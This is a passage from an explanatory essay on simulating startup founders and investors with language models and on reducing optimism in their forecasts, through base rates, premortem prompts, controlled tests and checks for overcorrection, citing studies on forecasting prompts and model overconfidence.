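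Even the large gains may mean little, because the method seems to correct the persona with the same text that the model then has to reproduce. The persona can absorb that text's content. A fairer test would use other texts by the same person, but Yao and colleagues don't describe one. They tested resemblance, not accuracy or optimism, and their measure might barely distinguish a founder who puts a company's chances at 80% from one who puts them at 40%. The method also needs a real person to copy, so it can't be used for an invented founder such as Marta.

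In the doctoral dissertation *User Simulation via Language Models*, Kang (2026) argues that assistants are the wrong models for simulating people. Before post-training, a model has learned to continue texts by hundreds of millions of different people, and post-training suppresses much of that variety. Kang therefore uses models without post-training. The model first answers an open question, such as "Tell me about yourself", with a life story. The researcher picks stories whose authors would fit the desired demographics, and the model answers further questions as a continuation of each story.

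Kang reports that models without assistant post-training predict what people say in conversation better than assistants do and give more varied answers. When prompted with life stories, they also matched the results of large American opinion surveys more closely than when prompted with other kinds of personas. These tests measured how closely the models match real people, and none involved founders or optimism.

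The approach could remove any cheerfulness that comes from post-training, and a freely written life story might include a failed business that nobody thought to ask for. But the approach can't restore failures that are missing from the training text. Cho and Koshiyama compared models before and after post-training, but their score doesn't show which models were more hopeful. Kang also proposes a hybrid in which the original model writes several replies and an assistant picks the best, which could bring the cheerfulness back if the assistant prefers cheerful replies.

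### A worked example

The following prompts are an illustration, and nobody has tested the longer one. A plain prompt for a simulated investor might read:

> You are an experienced investor in young software companies. Read this description of Marta's company. How likely is it to succeed, from 0 to 100?

A version designed to counter optimism might read:

> You are an experienced investor in young software companies. Success means that a company is still trading in five years. Of 100 companies like this one, 40 lasted that long. Here are the records of ten of them. Six closed: [customers and savings after eight months, date of closure, reasons given by founders and customers]. Four are still trading: [the same details]. Read this description of Marta's company. Before you give a number, imagine that it has closed within five years and list the most likely causes. Then imagine that it is still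 trading and list the most likely causes. What is the chance, from 0 to 100, that the company will still be trading in five years?

In a separate chat, the same prompt ends by asking for the chance that the company will have closed.

The records include survivors because failures alone would mislead the model too. If all six closed companies had only two customers after eight months, that would look like a bad sign for Marta, unless the records showed that the four survivors also had only two at that point. Six failures and four survivors match the base rate, so the examples don't suggest a different one.

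Listing causes of failure is a form of premortem, in which people imagine that a decision has gone wrong and ask why. *Could you be wrong* (2025), which recommends such prompts for language models, cites an experiment by Herzog and Hertwig. People answered factual questions, considered why they might be wrong, and answered again. Combining the two answers improved their accuracy about ten times as much as it did for people who simply answered twice. The example prompt asks for causes of failure before any number because an early estimate can pull later ones towards it, as Zeng and Zhang found. It also asks for causes of survival so that it doesn't only push estimates down. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes a similar two-sided premortem, asking the model to imagine that a forecast was too high and then that it was too low.

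Asking separately about survival and closure helps cancel a model's tendency to give high numbers to whatever a question asks about. As with reversed questions in a survey, the researcher subtracts the closure estimate from 100% and averages the result with the survival estimate. This doesn't remove optimism, which raises the survival estimate and lowers the closure estimate.

Experiments with similar instructions give little reason to expect large gains. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts with four models from 2024 on 100 questions about politics, economics, weather and other subjects. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores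 0.25. The four models averaged between 0.21 and 0.23.

| Added instruction | Average forecast | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.3% | |
| Start from the base rate | 42.8% | −0.011 |
| List pros and cons | 44.8% | −0.009 |
| Do a premortem | 46.9% | −0.008 |
| Beware of overconfidence | 45.8% | 0.000 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | 47.6% | +0.030 |

Only the last change in the table was statistically significant, and it made the forecasts worse. The premortem didn't lower the average forecast. A second study, which included OpenAI's early reasoning models o1 and o1-mini, found no prompt that reliably helped either.

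The worked prompt might still help despite these results, because it supplies a base rate and actual cases, whereas Schoenegger and colleagues asked models to recall a base rate. Their questions also weren't about startups, and "yes" was often neither good nor bad news, so the average forecasts don't measure optimism.

### Testing each addition

To find out which parts of the longer prompt work, a researcher needs past ventures with known outcomes, and descriptions of them written before those outcomes. Ideally, the outcomes are also more recent than the model's training data. The researcher can use half of the ventures to draft the prompt and keep the other half for the final test. The base rate and the example companies must not come from the test half.

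The researcher would start with the plain prompt plus the definition of success, so that success means the same thing in every version. They would then add the base rate, the records, the causes and the separate questions, one at a time. Testing the full prompt with one part removed is also useful, because two parts may have the same effect. If removing the records doesn't change the answers, the base rate alone may be enough.

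Some additions to the prompt need a control of similar length. Asking for causes makes the model write several paragraphs before it answers, and the extra writing could help regardless of its content. A fair control would be to ask the model for an equally long summary of the company. When the addition is a set of records, the control could be records of unrelated companies.

Each version's average estimate should then be close to the share of ventures that survived, and survivors should get higher estimates than ventures that closed. Small samples make both checks unreliable. With 100 ventures and a true survival rate of 40%, the observed rate can easily be anywhere from 30% to 50% by chance.

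### Overcorrection

The second check is necessary because a prompt can correct the average by making all of the model's predictions more pessimistic. In this invented example, 40% of the ventures survive.

| Prompt | Average estimate for survivors | Average estimate for closures | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 75% | 65% | 69% |
| Gloomier | 46% | 36% | 40% |
| More discerning | 58% | 28% | 40% |

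Both corrected prompts produce estimates with the right average. But the gloomier prompt only lowers every estimate by 29 points, which an investor could do without changing the prompt, so the gap between the estimates for survivors and closures is still 10 points. The more discerning prompt widens that gap to 30 points, which makes its estimates more useful for choosing between ventures.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found both patterns in models judging software. They had three models attempt 100 programming tasks, then asked the same models how likely each solution was to work. All three gave estimates that were far too high. GPT-5.2 Codex, for example, estimated 73% on average, but only 35% of its solutions worked. The researchers then told the models to look for faults before estimating.

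| Model | Drop in estimates for working solutions | Drop in estimates for failed solutions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |

GPT-5.2 Codex lowered its estimates for good and bad solutions alike. The other two models lowered theirs more for failed solutions, as a good reviewer should, but with 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance. For GPT-5.2 Codex, a simple formula that converted the original estimates into observed success rates corrected the overconfidence much better than prompting it to look for faults did. An investor with enough past cases could do the same for startups. Such a formula can't improve the ranking, but a fault-finding prompt might.

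Faults in a program are also easier to check than faults in a business. A model that looks for reasons Marta might fail will always find some, because every young company has few customers and little money. These reasons are useful only if they apply more often to companies that close than to those that survive.

A more cautious model can miss more successful founders even when it becomes more discerning. With the best rules in the test by Mu and colleagues, GPT-4o mini missed 80 of the 100 successful founders, compared with 47 under the plain prompt. This may suit an investor who can back only a few companies and wants most of them to work, but it would be a poor way to screen pitches for a fund whose profits depend on one or two enormous successes.

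Even an accurate correction can make a simulated founder less realistic, because real founders are more hopeful than the odds justify. If a prompt makes Marta recite the base rate of failure and list the causes of her coming failure before every answer, she will no longer talk like most people who have just started a company.

A correction for simulated founders therefore needs a different test, which compares the odds they give their companies with the odds real founders at the same stage give theirs. Someone who needs both a realistic founder and a realistic forecast could use two prompts, one in which Marta gives her own odds in character and another, without her persona, to estimate the company's chances.
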